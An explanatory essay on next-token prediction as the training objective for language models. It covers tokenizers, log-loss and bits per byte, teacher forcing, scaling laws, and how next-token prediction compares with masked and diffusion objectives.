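# Next-token prediction as the training objective for language models, and its links to compression

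## What is a model doing when it predicts the next token?

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. A large language model is a neural network that does this using billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and does it well enough to hold a conversation, summarize a contract or write working software. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Developers build nearly all of them in roughly the same way. They collect a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and adjust the weights until the network gives high probability to each next piece of text, or token, given everything before it. This training task is called next-token prediction. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) traces the idea to papers that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, published in 1948 and 1951.

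Next-token prediction is easy to describe, but people disagree about what it implies. Some think a system trained this way can only ever be an elaborate autocomplete, while others think that predicting text well enough requires most of what we would call understanding. To assess these views, it helps to know first what the network takes in, what it puts out, and how developers score it.

### Tokens and probabilities

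Before text reaches the network, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single bytes. A byte is the unit in which computers store text. An unaccented English letter takes one byte, and characters in most other scripts take more. The full list of possible tokens is called the vocabulary.

Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which began as a method for compressing files. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) gives a small example with the alphabet a, b, c and the text "abcababc". The most frequent pair of neighbors is "ab", so a new symbol d replaces it, and the text becomes "dcddc". Now "dc" is the most frequent pair, so a new symbol e replaces it, and the text becomes "ede". The text has shrunk from eight symbols to three, while the vocabulary has grown from three entries to five. Real tokenizers repeat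 this step many thousands of times. According to *The Efficiency Gap in Byte Modeling* (2026), the Llama-2 tokenizer has 32,000 entries and averages 3.74 bytes per token, GPT-2's has 50,257 entries and averages 4.16 bytes, and Llama-3's has 128,000 entries and averages 4.36 bytes. *Solar Open Technical Report* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives a count of 200,019 entries for OpenAI's gpt-oss.

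Given a sequence of tokens, the network outputs a probability for every entry in the vocabulary, and they add up to one. After "The cat sat on the", a decent model gives " mat" a high probability, " floor" and " sofa" lower ones, and " parliament" a tiny one. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes the task as a series of classification problems, one at each position, with the vocabulary as the set of classes.

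A distribution over one token may look like a small thing to have. The chain rule of probability turns a run of such distributions into a probability for an entire text:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The probability of a text is the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on to the end. This identity holds for any distribution over sequences. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that some next-token predictor therefore exists for every way of producing text, including ways that involve planning the last sentence before the first. So the observation that people do not compose one word at a time does not show that a next-token predictor cannot produce text as they do. But the identity does not establish whether training will find the right predictor, or how large a network would have to be to represent it. In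 practice, a model has to use the same weights at every position, up to a maximum length called the context window. Baptista and colleagues put this length at 4,096 tokens for Llama-2 and up to 128,000 for some later Llama models.

### Log-loss and its units

To train the network, developers need a number that measures how well it predicted a piece of real text. They use log-loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is zero for a probability of one, one bit for a half, two bits for a quarter, and one more bit for each further halving. The loss has no upper limit, so a token that the network gave a probability near zero produces a very large loss if it occurs.

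A tokenizer might split the sentence "The cat sat down." into five tokens, attaching each space to the word that follows it. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Token | Bytes | Probability, given the tokens before it | Log-loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | 3 | 1/16 | 4 |
| " cat" | 4 | 1/256 | 8 |
| " sat" | 4 | 1/8 | 3 |
| " down" | 5 | 1/8 | 3 |
| "." | 1 | 1/4 | 2 |
| Whole sentence | 17 | 1/1,048,576 | 20 |

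Multiplying the five probabilities gives the sentence a probability of about one in a million. The logarithm turns that product into a sum, 20 bits, which is an average of 4 bits per token. This average is also called the cross-entropy loss. Machine-learning software usually takes natural logarithms, which changes only the scale, from bits to nats. One bit is ln 2, or about 0.693 nats, so the same sentence has a total loss of 13.86 nats, or 2.77 nats per token.

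Baptista and colleagues show why models are trained on log-loss rather than on the share of tokens guessed correctly. Minimizing the expected log-loss is the same as minimizing the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, between the model and the process that produced the text. If " down" follows "The cat sat" one time in eight, giving it a probability of 1/8 produces a lower average loss than any higher or lower probability. Even the best possible model has a loss above zero, because the words so far seldom determine what comes next. Log-loss therefore rewards a model for matching the frequencies in the text, whether or not the text is factually correct.

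The per-token average has an awkward feature. Suppose another tokenizer treats " sat down" as one token, and the model again gives the sentence one chance in a million. The total is still 20 bits, but over four tokens it comes to 5 bits each, which looks worse although the prediction was exactly as good. Researchers therefore often divide by bytes instead, since the byte count belongs to the text. The toy sentence costs 20/17, or 1.18 bits per byte. *The Pile* (2021), which introduced a large public training dataset, gives the conversion from a loss in nats:

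bits per byte = (tokens ÷ bytes) × (nats per token ÷ ln 2)

For the example, this is 5/17 × 2.77/0.693, which is again 1.18. The example's 5/17 tokens per byte, or 0.294, is realistic, since the GPT-2 tokenizer produces 0.29335 tokens per byte over the whole Pile.

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI ran a contest called Parameter Golf. Entrants had ten minutes on eight H100 chips to train a model whose code and compressed weights together had to fit in 16 megabytes. *Parameter Golf* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026) reports that the best verified score fell from 1.2244 to 1.058 bits per byte in 43 days. Entrants achieved an early gain of 0.032 without changing the model, by scoring each token with 960 tokens of preceding text as input, about twice the average in the original procedure. A model's loss therefore depends partly on how much context it is given.

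Bits per byte is not entirely independent of the tokenizer, although Paudel and Sheshappanavar, like many others, describe it that way. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) showed this in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* by scoring untrained models. An untrained network that spreads its probability evenly over the 256 possible bytes needs exactly 8 bits per byte. One that spreads it evenly over GPT-2's 50,257 tokens needs 15.6 bits per token, which is only about 4.6 bits per byte at the Pile's ratio of tokens to bytes. The whole difference comes from the tokenizer, whose merges already reflect which strings are common. On English web text, Schaeffer and Koyejo found that untrained models score best with a vocabulary of about 24,000. Bits per byte still correctly measures how many bits a given model and tokenizer need for a text (its code length, in compression terms), but a small gap between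 two models with different tokenizers may be partly due to the tokenizers.

### Teacher forcing and generation

During this kind of training, the network reads an existing passage rather than generating text. At each position, it outputs a probability distribution for the next token based on the true tokens before that point. In the example, it gave " cat" one chance in 256, but its input for the following prediction is still "The cat". Researchers call this teacher forcing and usually cite a 1989 paper by Williams and Zipser for it. Because the true text is known in advance, the network can predict the tokens at all positions in parallel, as *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* notes. The training procedure then computes the loss and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it.

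During generation, the network takes the user's prompt and outputs a probability distribution over the next token. A separate routine picks one token, either the most probable one or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, then appends it to the input and runs the network again. From the second generated token on, the input therefore includes the network's own earlier output. If the routine draws " committee" after "The", all later text continues from "The committee", with no true text to correct it.

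This mismatch is usually called exposure bias. *Generalization in Generation* (2019) describes the concern that, because sampling never takes place in training, the model cannot learn to cope with its own mistakes. Bachmann and Nagarajan work through the critics' calculation, in which an error rate of 1 percent per token gives about an 86 percent chance of at least one error within 200 tokens. The figure is less damning than it looks, because it assumes that exactly one response is right, although most prompts have many acceptable continuations, and it leaves out any outer program that checks the output and backtracks. Bachmann and Nagarajan also insist that it concerns only how the model is run. They consider it a separate and more serious question whether teacher forcing produces an accurate predictor in the first place. A theorem in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*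 (2025) gives a more favorable result. If some test could tell a model's output from the training text by examining several tokens at a time, that test could be used to lower the next-token loss. Under the theorem's assumptions, a model whose loss has really been minimized should therefore pass such tests.

### Pretraining, base models and post-training

Developers first apply this procedure in pretraining, usually at the largest scale, to produce a base model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Meta pretrained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens.

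*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later training stages, describes a base model as continuing the user's text rather than answering it. Given a request for a letter to a landlord, the model may well produce a second request, as if the first had come from a list of writing exercises. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) demonstrates this with a small Ministral base model, which continues an instruction as it would any other text.

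Post-training turns a pretrained model into something people can use. It commonly starts with supervised fine-tuning on pairs of instructions and good responses. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, explain that the objective is still next-token log-loss, but special markers separate the instruction from the response, and only the response tokens count toward the loss. Preference tuning follows, using pairs of answers of which people liked one better. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model's own attempts, for instance when a program confirms a mathematical result. Baptista and colleagues point out that pretraining and fine-tuning need only existing text, while reinforcement learning requires the model to generate text during training, so its own output shapes its weights.

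The boundary between pretraining and post-training has become less clear. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) report that leading models now go through a "midtraining" stage between the two. Their own midtraining uses hundreds of billions of tokens of software repositories, commit histories and build logs, with a small share of records of AI agents at work. Chan and colleagues count midtraining as the last part of pretraining. By that definition, a current base model may already have been trained on a good deal of data that its developers chose with later tasks in mind.

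### Objective, trained network and use

People use the phrase "next-token predictor" to describe how a model is trained, what the network computes, or what the finished model is for. They often switch between these meanings in the middle of an argument without saying so.

The training objective is a score that a training procedure uses to change the network's weights. The score is not part of the trained network, which is a fixed function from token sequences to probability distributions. The objective affected that function only through its outputs on the training text. It did not specify how the network computes those outputs, and very different internal procedures could give the same probabilities.

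In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes research at Anthropic on how a Claude model predicts where a line of text will break, a literal case of next-token prediction. The researchers found that the network represents its position in the line along helical curves in a six-dimensional space and rotates these curves to make the comparisons it needs. Nobody would have expected this from the log-loss formula. Alexander compares training to evolution, which selected human brains for survival and reproduction, although a person doing a sum is carrying the one and not thinking about offspring. The comparison is a good argument against inferring a model's inner process from its training criterion, but identifying that process requires evidence like the line-break research.

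What a user wants from a model can also differ from what the training objective rewards. Chan and colleagues ask what a base model should do with a prompt of the form "Question: … Answer:". Good textbooks sometimes print a wrong answer there and then explain the mistake, and the researchers found such passages in a real pretraining corpus, including one on a common error in applying supply and demand. A base model that continues with a wrong answer and a correction may therefore be predicting well, even though a user who wanted the answer will call it an error. Log-loss does reward the right answer wherever the training text gives it, so Chan and colleagues' conclusion that correct reasoning in a base model is purely incidental to its objective seems too strong. Still, they are right that predicting the text well and giving the user what they want are different standards, and that a model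 can fail one without failing the other.

Does later training then make a model something other than a next-token predictor? Three philosophers say yes: Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*. A thing's function can change, they argue, once its makers start to improve it for a new purpose. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy when the manufacturer added colors and molds. WD-40, by contrast, remains a water displacer however many people lubricate hinges with it, because the company never reworked the formula for that. Post-training puts chat models on the side of Play-Doh. On the same reasoning a base model fresh from pretraining is still just a next-token predictor, whatever anyone does with it. They quote Murray Shanahan for the opposing view, that next-token prediction is, as a matter of engineering, what these systems do, and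 that the remarkable thing is how much it suffices for. I see less conflict here than they do

, since Shanahan is describing the network's computation and they are describing what its makers shaped it for.

Their other argument is stronger. If one system is trained to answer questions about baseball and another to give baking advice, both predict tokens, so token prediction cannot explain why the first can list the no-hitters of the 1970s but gives poor answers about whisking eggs. The explanation has to include what each network has learned. Post-training also changes what the output numbers mean. After reinforcement learning, they are still probabilities over the vocabulary, but they give the chance that the system will pick each token next, rather than estimating which token would come next in some existing body of text.

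## Why did next-token prediction displace other training objectives?

For decades, researchers used next-token prediction mainly to build one component of larger systems. A speech recognizer, for example, uses a language model's probabilities to rank "recognize speech" above the similar-sounding "wreck a nice beach". Researchers began using next-token prediction as general preparation for other tasks only around 2015, and for some years after that, other training objectives often gave better results.

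### From word counts to pretraining

The earliest language models were tables of counts. An n-gram model estimates the probability of a word from how often it followed the previous n − 1 words in a training corpus. With n = 3, the prediction after "the old cat sat" depends only on "cat sat". As n grows, the counts quickly become too sparse to be useful. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10¹² three-word sequences, and most of the sensible ones never appear in the corpus. Smoothing formulas reserve some probability for unseen sequences, but a high count for "the cat sat" still contributes nothing to the estimate for "the ferret sat".

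Yoshua Bengio and colleagues replaced the table with a neural network in *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (2003). Their network assigned each word a vector of learned numbers and computed the next word's probability from the vectors of the few words before it. Words that occur in similar surroundings end up with similar vectors, so what the network learns about "cat" also applies to "ferret". The training objective was the same log-loss that today's models use, but the context was limited to a short, fixed window.

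Recurrent networks removed the fixed context window. They process a text one token at a time and carry a list of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next, so information from the first sentence can in principle affect a prediction pages later. The most successful type was the LSTM (long short-term memory), whose gates help preserve information over many steps. Training was often unstable, and it was slow because each step could not begin until the previous one had finished.

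In *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning*, Dai and Le (2015) tried to fix this instability by first training an LSTM on unlabeled text, then using its weights as the starting point for a classifier. They compared two pretraining tasks, next-word prediction and a sequence autoencoder, in which the network reads a whole document and then reproduces it. On IMDB, a set of movie reviews to classify as positive or negative, the error rate was 13.50 percent without pretraining, 7.64 percent after next-word prediction and 7.24 percent after the autoencoder. (The 7.64 comes from the paper's table; its text gives 8.98, which would still place next-word prediction second.) Next-word prediction did slightly better than the autoencoder on a set of newsgroup posts, with an error rate of 15.3 percent against 15.6. On the single sentences of the Rotten Tomatoes set, it did worse than no pretraining. Dai and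 Le suggested that next-word prediction was too short-term an objective to make the hidden state hold much beyond what helps predict the next few words.

### The sentiment neuron

Two years later, an experiment at OpenAI cast doubt on that explanation. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network to predict the next byte, an even more short-term task than predicting the next word. The network, a single-layer LSTM variant with 4,096 units, made one pass over 82 million Amazon product reviews (about 38 billion bytes), which took a month on four graphics processors. It reached 1.12 bits per byte.

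They then froze the network, ran labeled sentences through it, and fitted a simple linear classifier to its final state. This classifier was right 91.8 percent of the time on the positive-or-negative version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from movie reviews. The previous record, set by an ensemble of 30 models, was 90.2 percent. With a few dozen labeled examples or fewer, the classifier matched some earlier systems trained on the full set.

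The classifier's weights showed that it relied almost entirely on one of the 4,096 units. That unit's value was high in favorable passages and low in unfavorable ones, and it changed when the tone shifted within a review. A threshold on this value alone classified IMDB reviews with 92.30 percent accuracy, compared with 92.88 percent for all 4,096 units together. The best system at the time, which had used labels in training, reached 94.09 percent. Fixing the unit's value at the positive end also made the network generate praise, while fixing it at the negative end produced mostly complaints.

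Radford and his colleagues set out to learn a representation of sentiment, and they picked product reviews for that reason. Surprisingly, byte prediction concentrated that representation in a single unit. One explanation is that a reviewer's anger affects which words come next, so a network that tracks the anger gets a lower loss. Popular accounts tend to overstate how accidental the result was. *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over*, in The New Atlantis, for instance, describes Radford as having unintentionally built a sentiment classifier.

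The same choice of corpus also limited the results. On a large set of Yelp reviews, which discuss service and atmosphere, the classifier reached 95.22 percent accuracy, slightly below the 95.64 percent of a linear model over counts of word sequences. It did clearly worse than earlier methods on a test of whether two image captions mean similar things. Radford and colleagues attributed this to training only on product reviews, and the natural remedy was to train on more varied text.

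### GPT, BERT and T5

The network architecture changed before the training data did. In 2017, researchers at Google published the Transformer, which uses a mechanism called attention to relate the positions in a text to one another and can process all of them in parallel during training. OpenAI's first GPT model, released in June 2018, was a Transformer trained by next-token prediction on books and then fine-tuned separately for each task.

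Google's BERT followed in October with a different objective, called masked language modeling. BERT's training procedure picks about 15 percent of the tokens, hides most of them, and trains the network to recover them from the words on both sides. This suits the tests that mattered in 2018, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, because the whole text is available from the start. Later words can then help settle the meaning of earlier ones, as "steep and muddy" does for "bank" in "the bank was steep and muddy." BERT beat GPT on these tests, even in a version of about the same size.

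T5, also from Google, extended masking to tasks that produce text. Its training hides short spans of words, and the network writes them out in order. T5 uses an encoder, which reads the input in both directions, and a separate decoder, which writes the output from left to right. For models that developers would fine-tune on one task at a time, this arrangement did better than a GPT-style decoder alone, and by 2019 masked training was the favored objective.

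With GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020), OpenAI kept next-token prediction, made the network much larger (1.5 billion and then 175 billion parameters), and stopped fine-tuning for each task. To get a summary from GPT-2, researchers added "TL;DR:" to the end of an article and let the model continue. With GPT-3, they put a few worked examples in the prompt, followed by a new case. Fine-tuned systems still scored higher on many benchmarks, but each needed its own labeled data and its own set of weights. GPT-3's advantage was that it could attempt a new task as soon as someone described it.

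### Scaling laws

OpenAI decided to spend millions of dollars on GPT-3 partly because of a forecast. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that the log-loss of next-token models falls as a power law in the number of parameters, the amount of text and the computation used in training. Each tenfold increase in any one of these reduces the loss by the same proportion. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

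A recent fit shows how gradual the decline is. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, trained next-token models on budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ arithmetic operations and found that the best achievable loss, in nats per token, follows

L(C) = 40.95 × C^(−0.0618)

where C is the number of operations. This gives 2.74 nats at 10¹⁹ operations and 2.38 nats at 10²⁰. Ten times the computation lowers the loss by 13 percent. The formula cannot hold forever, since it heads toward zero and text always keeps some uncertainty, but it serves well inside the range of the measurements.

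Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind used a formula with a floor in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and E the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. The constants published by Hoffmann and colleagues are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. For Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, the parameter term is 0.05 and the data term is 0.25, so the shortage of text accounts for most of the avoidable loss. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore used a similar amount of computation to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula predicts a loss of 1.94 nats for Chinchilla and 1.99 for Gopher, and Chinchilla beat Gopher on most benchmarks. Their rule of thumb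 of about 20 tokens per parameter replaced Kaplan's advice to use most of any extra computation for a larger network.

A developer who fits a power law to the losses of small, cheap runs can roughly predict the loss of an expensive one. But other training objectives also follow power laws, with similar slopes, so scaling laws better explain why companies were willing to enlarge their models than why those models predict the next token.

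### Practical advantages of the objective

The advantage people usually mention first is that next-token prediction needs no labels, since any text supplies both the context and the token to predict. BERT and T5 also had this advantage, which let language models learn from the web when other kinds of machine learning still depended on paid annotators.

Next-token prediction provides a denser training signal than the alternatives. A GPT-style Transformer can train on all positions in parallel because a causal mask hides the later tokens from each one. Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?*, compared the objectives on sequences of 626 tokens. Next-token prediction computes a loss on all 626. Prefix language modeling, in which the network reads a randomly chosen opening in both directions and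 predicts only the rest, computes a loss on half of them on average. T5's span masking leaves about 512 input tokens and 114 target tokens, so it computes a loss on only 18 percent. Masked training therefore uses most of its computation on tokens that are never scored. These percentages don't directly measure efficiency, however, because predicting a token from both sides can teach the network something that predicting it from the left cannot.

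Next-token models also give an exact probability for a whole text, by the chain rule. Developers can use this number to compare models, fit a scaling curve, or find out to which of two answers a model assigns a higher probability. BERT gives the probability of each hidden word given the words around it, and multiplying these probabilities does not yield the probability of the sentence.

Apart from exposure bias, a next-token model performs the same operation in generation as in training. BERT's training did not match its later use, because its training input contained blanks that ordinary text lacks and it was never trained to extend a text beyond its end. The causal mask also reduces computation during generation. Since the network's results for earlier tokens do not depend on later ones, software can store them in a KV cache and reuse them for each new token. A network that reads in both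 directions has to recompute its results for the whole text whenever a word changes.

Next-token prediction probably displaced other objectives because, as GPT-2 demonstrated, a model trained only to continue text can be prompted to attempt many different tasks. Translation, arithmetic, classification and conversation can all be written as text to continue. Any task could also be written as text for T5, but in practice the model needed further training before anyone could prompt it.

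### Comparing objectives under equal conditions

GPT-3 differed from BERT and T5 in size, data and architecture, so its success is weak evidence about the effect of the objective alone. In a study for the BigScience project, Thomas Wang and colleagues controlled for these differences as far as they could. They pretrained six combinations of architecture and objective on 168 billion tokens of web text. The decoder-only models had 4.8 billion parameters and the encoder-decoder models had 11 billion, because models of those sizes take about the same computation to train. The researchers then tested the models on about 30 tasks without examples or task-specific training.

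| Model after pretraining only | Average accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| Decoder, next-token prediction | 44.2 |
| Decoder reading a prefix in both directions | 43.5 |
| Encoder-decoder reading a prefix in both directions | 39.9 |
| Random guessing | 32.9 |

The margin over the second row is small, and much of it came from LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage and is therefore a form of next-token prediction. On a second benchmark, all three models scored close to chance. The table omits masked models because they were of no use at this stage without further training.

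The order reversed when the researchers fine-tuned every model on 13 billion tokens of mixed tasks written as instructions. The encoder-decoder with masked pretraining then did best on both benchmarks, by a wide margin on one.

This result complicates any simple claim that next-token prediction won on merit, because every later chatbot has gone through similar fine-tuning. Developers may not have returned to masked pretraining because the study showed its advantage mostly on tasks with short, checkable answers, often a choice between given options. Wang and colleagues noted that the winning model might not suit many open-ended tasks, such as writing at length, at which a decoder excels. Within a year, ChatGPT had made open-ended writing the main use of language models.

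They also found that a model trained on one objective could be adapted to the other. A decoder that had first learned next-token prediction learned the masked task 3.3 times faster than one starting from scratch, while the speedup in the reverse direction was 1.6 times. Developers who wanted both kinds of model would therefore use the least compute by starting with next-token prediction. This was a modest technical reason to favor the method that most laboratories were already using.

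*UL2* (2022), by Yi Tay and colleagues at Google, combined the objectives by training a model on a mixture of seven tasks in three groups. One group hid short spans, as T5 did; another hid long spans or a large share of the text; and the third removed the end of a passage, which is close to ordinary next-token prediction. A marker at the start of each example indicated the group, and users could later put the same marker in a prompt to switch modes. *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* (2022) applied the mixture in a brief extra stage of training to PaLM, a large next-token model that Google had already trained. According to *Birdie* (2024), a later paper on training objectives, a revised version of UL2 for decoder-only models added plain next-token prediction to the mixture, and where the mixture did not beat plain next-token training, the differences tended to be small. Mixing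 objectives could help, but apparently not enough to make most developers take on seven tasks and their settings.

Masked training still had one clear practical advantage, the ability to fill gaps. A programmer adding code in the middle of a file, for example, needs it to fit what comes after as well as what comes before. *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle* (Bavarian, Jun and colleagues, 2022) showed that a next-token model can learn to do this from rearranged data. They split documents into a beginning, a middle and an end, then moved the middle to the end, with markers at the joins. "The cat / sat / down." becomes "The cat / down. / sat". The model still predicts tokens from left to right, but it can now use the end of the document when predicting the middle. Across a wide range of model sizes, Bavarian and colleagues found that this did not harm ordinary left-to-right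 generation, even when they rearranged a large fraction of the documents. Filling gaps was then no longer much of a reason to give up next-token prediction.

### Diffusion language models

The most serious current rival descends from BERT. A masked diffusion model learns to fill blanks at every level of damage, from a few missing words to an entirely empty page, and can therefore write a text from nothing. Training draws a masking rate t at random between 0 and 1, blanks each token with probability t, and scores the network on the blanks:

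loss = average over t of (1/t) × the sum of −log p(token | visible tokens) over all blanked tokens

The factor 1/t makes up for the smaller number of blanks at low masking rates. To generate text, the model starts from a row of blanks and fills them in over several rounds, typically beginning with the blanks it predicts most confidently.

This loss equals the average log-loss of predicting the tokens one at a time in a random order, whereas next-token prediction trains on a single order. A five-token sentence has 120 possible orders, and a diffusion model has to learn all of them, although most are of little use, such as one that requires guessing the third word from the fifth alone. The model is fast because it can fill many blanks per round, but it chooses the words within a round independently of each other. If either "New York" or "Los Angeles" would fit in two blanks, it may write "New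 Angeles" unless it fills them in separate rounds.

This flexibility requires more computation in training. A widely cited study by Shen Nie and colleagues found that a masked diffusion model needs about 16 times as much computation as a next-token model to reach the same loss. Guanghan Wang and colleagues, at Cornell and Amazon, repeated the measurement in 2026 with about 1,700 models, changing the method step by step.

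| Diffusion model | Training computation relative to next-token prediction |
|---|---|
| Whole sequence, scored by the usual bound | 17.8× |
| Whole sequence, exact likelihood | 12.8× |
| Blocks of 32 tokens, exact likelihood | 9.6× |
| The same, with a separate encoder and decoder | 7.8× |
| Blocks of 8, encoder and decoder | 4.6× |
| Blocks of 4, encoder and decoder | 3.0× |

The first step changed only how the loss was measured. Earlier studies had scored diffusion models by an upper bound on their loss, which averages over random orders that nobody uses for generation. The exact loss, under the order the model does use, is lower, and this difference accounts for more than a quarter of the published gap.

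The later steps are real improvements, but a good part of the fall from 12.8 to 3.0 comes from making diffusion more like next-token prediction. Block diffusion generates blocks of text from left to right and applies diffusion only inside each block. With blocks of one token, it would be next-token prediction. The gap also doesn't seem to close with scale. The fitted curve for whole-sequence diffusion is slightly steeper than the one for next-token models, but if both continued as straight lines, they would not meet until well past 10³⁵ operations.

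Other forms of diffusion may scale better than masking. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compared masking with uniform noise, which replaces words with random other words, so the network also has to work out which words are wrong. In models of 25 to 570 million parameters, uniform noise did slightly better than masking when computation was limited, and clearly better when training text was limited. The paper concludes that uniform diffusion might eventually outscale next-token training. That conclusion relies on an earlier finding that masked diffusion and next-token models scale alike, and the models tested are too small to confirm it. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also compares several kinds of diffusion, and still uses next-token models as the baseline.

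Results from complete systems are more mixed. ByteDance and Renmin University trained iLLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model, from scratch on 12 trillion tokens. According to The Decoder's *ByteDance's "iLLaDA" is a diffusion language model that keeps up with Qwen2.5*, the base model averaged 63.9 points on eight benchmarks, against 63.3 for Qwen2.5 7B, a next-token model trained on 18 trillion tokens. Measured by the usual product of parameters and tokens, iLLaDA took less computation to train. That is hard to reconcile with a computation penalty of eight or twelve times, but the two models learned from different data and Qwen2.5 dates from 2024, so the result may reflect two years of progress in preparing text more than the difference in objectives. After post-training, Qwen2.5 led by 77.1 to 67.1, which iLLaDA's developers attribute to the reinforcement learning that Qwen2.5 received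 and iLLaDA did not.

### When the text runs out

All the comparisons of training compute so far assume plenty of fresh text. In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) cite a projection that public human-written text could run out by 2028. They trained 100 next-token models and 100 diffusion models on only 25, 50 or 100 million distinct tokens, passing over the same text up to 800 times.

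After a single pass over 100 million tokens, the next-token models were far ahead of the diffusion models, with a loss of 7.07 against 10.65, though both were still very poor because they had hardly been trained. With more passes, the next-token models improved until about the 50th, where the best reached a loss of 3.71. They then began to overfit, fitting the training passages at the expense of new ones. The diffusion models kept improving through 500 passes, reaching a loss of 3.55.

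To describe the decline in value, Prabhudesai and colleagues use a formula by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues. If U is the number of distinct tokens and E the number of passes, the repeated data are worth

D′ = U + U × R × (1 − e^(−(E − 1)/R))

tokens of fresh text. R measures how well a method tolerates repetition, and they estimate it at about 32 for next-token models and 513 for diffusion. Four passes are then worth 3.9 passes' worth of new text for a next-token model, which is almost no loss. A hundred passes are worth about 31 for a next-token model and 91 for diffusion. The formula even flatters next-token prediction, since it lets the value of repetition level off but never turn negative, and the real models got worse.

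Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, found the same reversal in larger models. They trained one-billion-parameter models on 96 billion tokens each, varying the number of distinct tokens from 0.5 billion to 96 billion. Diffusion overtook next-token prediction when there was little distinct text. A diffusion model trained on 0.5 billion distinct tokens did about as well as a next-token model trained on 1.5 billion distinct tokens. When distinct text was abundant, next-token prediction kept its lead to the end of training.

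Researchers disagree about whether the objective deserves the credit. Prabhudesai and colleagues credit the variety of orders. Their next-token models came close to diffusion's loss when trained on 16 different orderings of each sequence, but randomly disabling attention connections or hiding input tokens did not help. Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, using a 0.6-billion-parameter model trained for 120 passes over 3 billion tokens.

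| Training method | Average accuracy on six benchmarks, % |
|---|---|
| Next-token prediction, standard settings | 46.83 |
| Next-token prediction, randomly blanked input | 47.98 |
| Masked diffusion | 48.08 |
| Next-token prediction, weight decay 0.5 | 49.95 |
| Next-token prediction, 10% dropout in the MLP layers | 51.30 |

Weight decay and dropout are decades-old methods for reducing overfitting. Weight decay pulls the weights toward zero during training, and dropout switches off a random share of the network's internal values. Developers who train on each text only once have little need for strong versions of either, so the standard settings are weak, which puts next-token prediction at a disadvantage when the text repeats.

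Part of this disagreement comes from differences in settings. Prabhudesai and colleagues tried dropout only in the attention layers, where Gao and colleagues also found little benefit, and they kept weight decay at 0.1, which Gao and colleagues found too weak to prevent overfitting. The two teams do disagree about blanking the input. Ni and colleagues also tested noise in the inputs and parameters of next-token models and report that it helped but did not close the gap with diffusion. However, Gao and colleagues tested only one model size, and their table has no diffusion model with the same stronger regularization. On heavily repeated text, diffusion clearly beats next-token training with the usual settings, but whether it beats next-token training with settings chosen for repetition is still open. *Destruction is a General Strategy to Learn Generation* (2026) makes the broader point that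 there are many ways to withhold part of the data from a model during training, and nobody has shown that diffusion is the best of them.

Even the results most favorable to diffusion imply that, with as much text as the largest current training runs use, it would need far more computation than those runs to match next-token prediction. Prabhudesai and colleagues estimate that the computation at which diffusion draws level grows as the 2.17th power of the number of distinct tokens, so doubling the text raises it about four and a half times. Their fitted line gives about 5 × 10¹⁹ operations for 100 million tokens. Extended to the roughly 15 trillion tokens of Llama 3, it gives nearly 10³¹, more than a hundred thousand times what the largest Llama 3 model took. An extrapolation over five orders of magnitude can't be trusted in detail, but it suggests that diffusion will be useful first in fields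 where text is scarce and computation is not, such as clinical records or rare programming languages.

### Merit and inheritance

Next-token prediction benefits from training methods already developed around it. Both Ni and colleagues and Prabhudesai and colleagues acknowledge that they trained their diffusion models with settings that others had tuned for next-token models. Post-training also favors next-token models, because reinforcement learning methods commonly use the probability of a model's answer, which a next-token model provides exactly. iLLaDA's ten-point deficit shows how far a model can fall behind without a comparable second stage.

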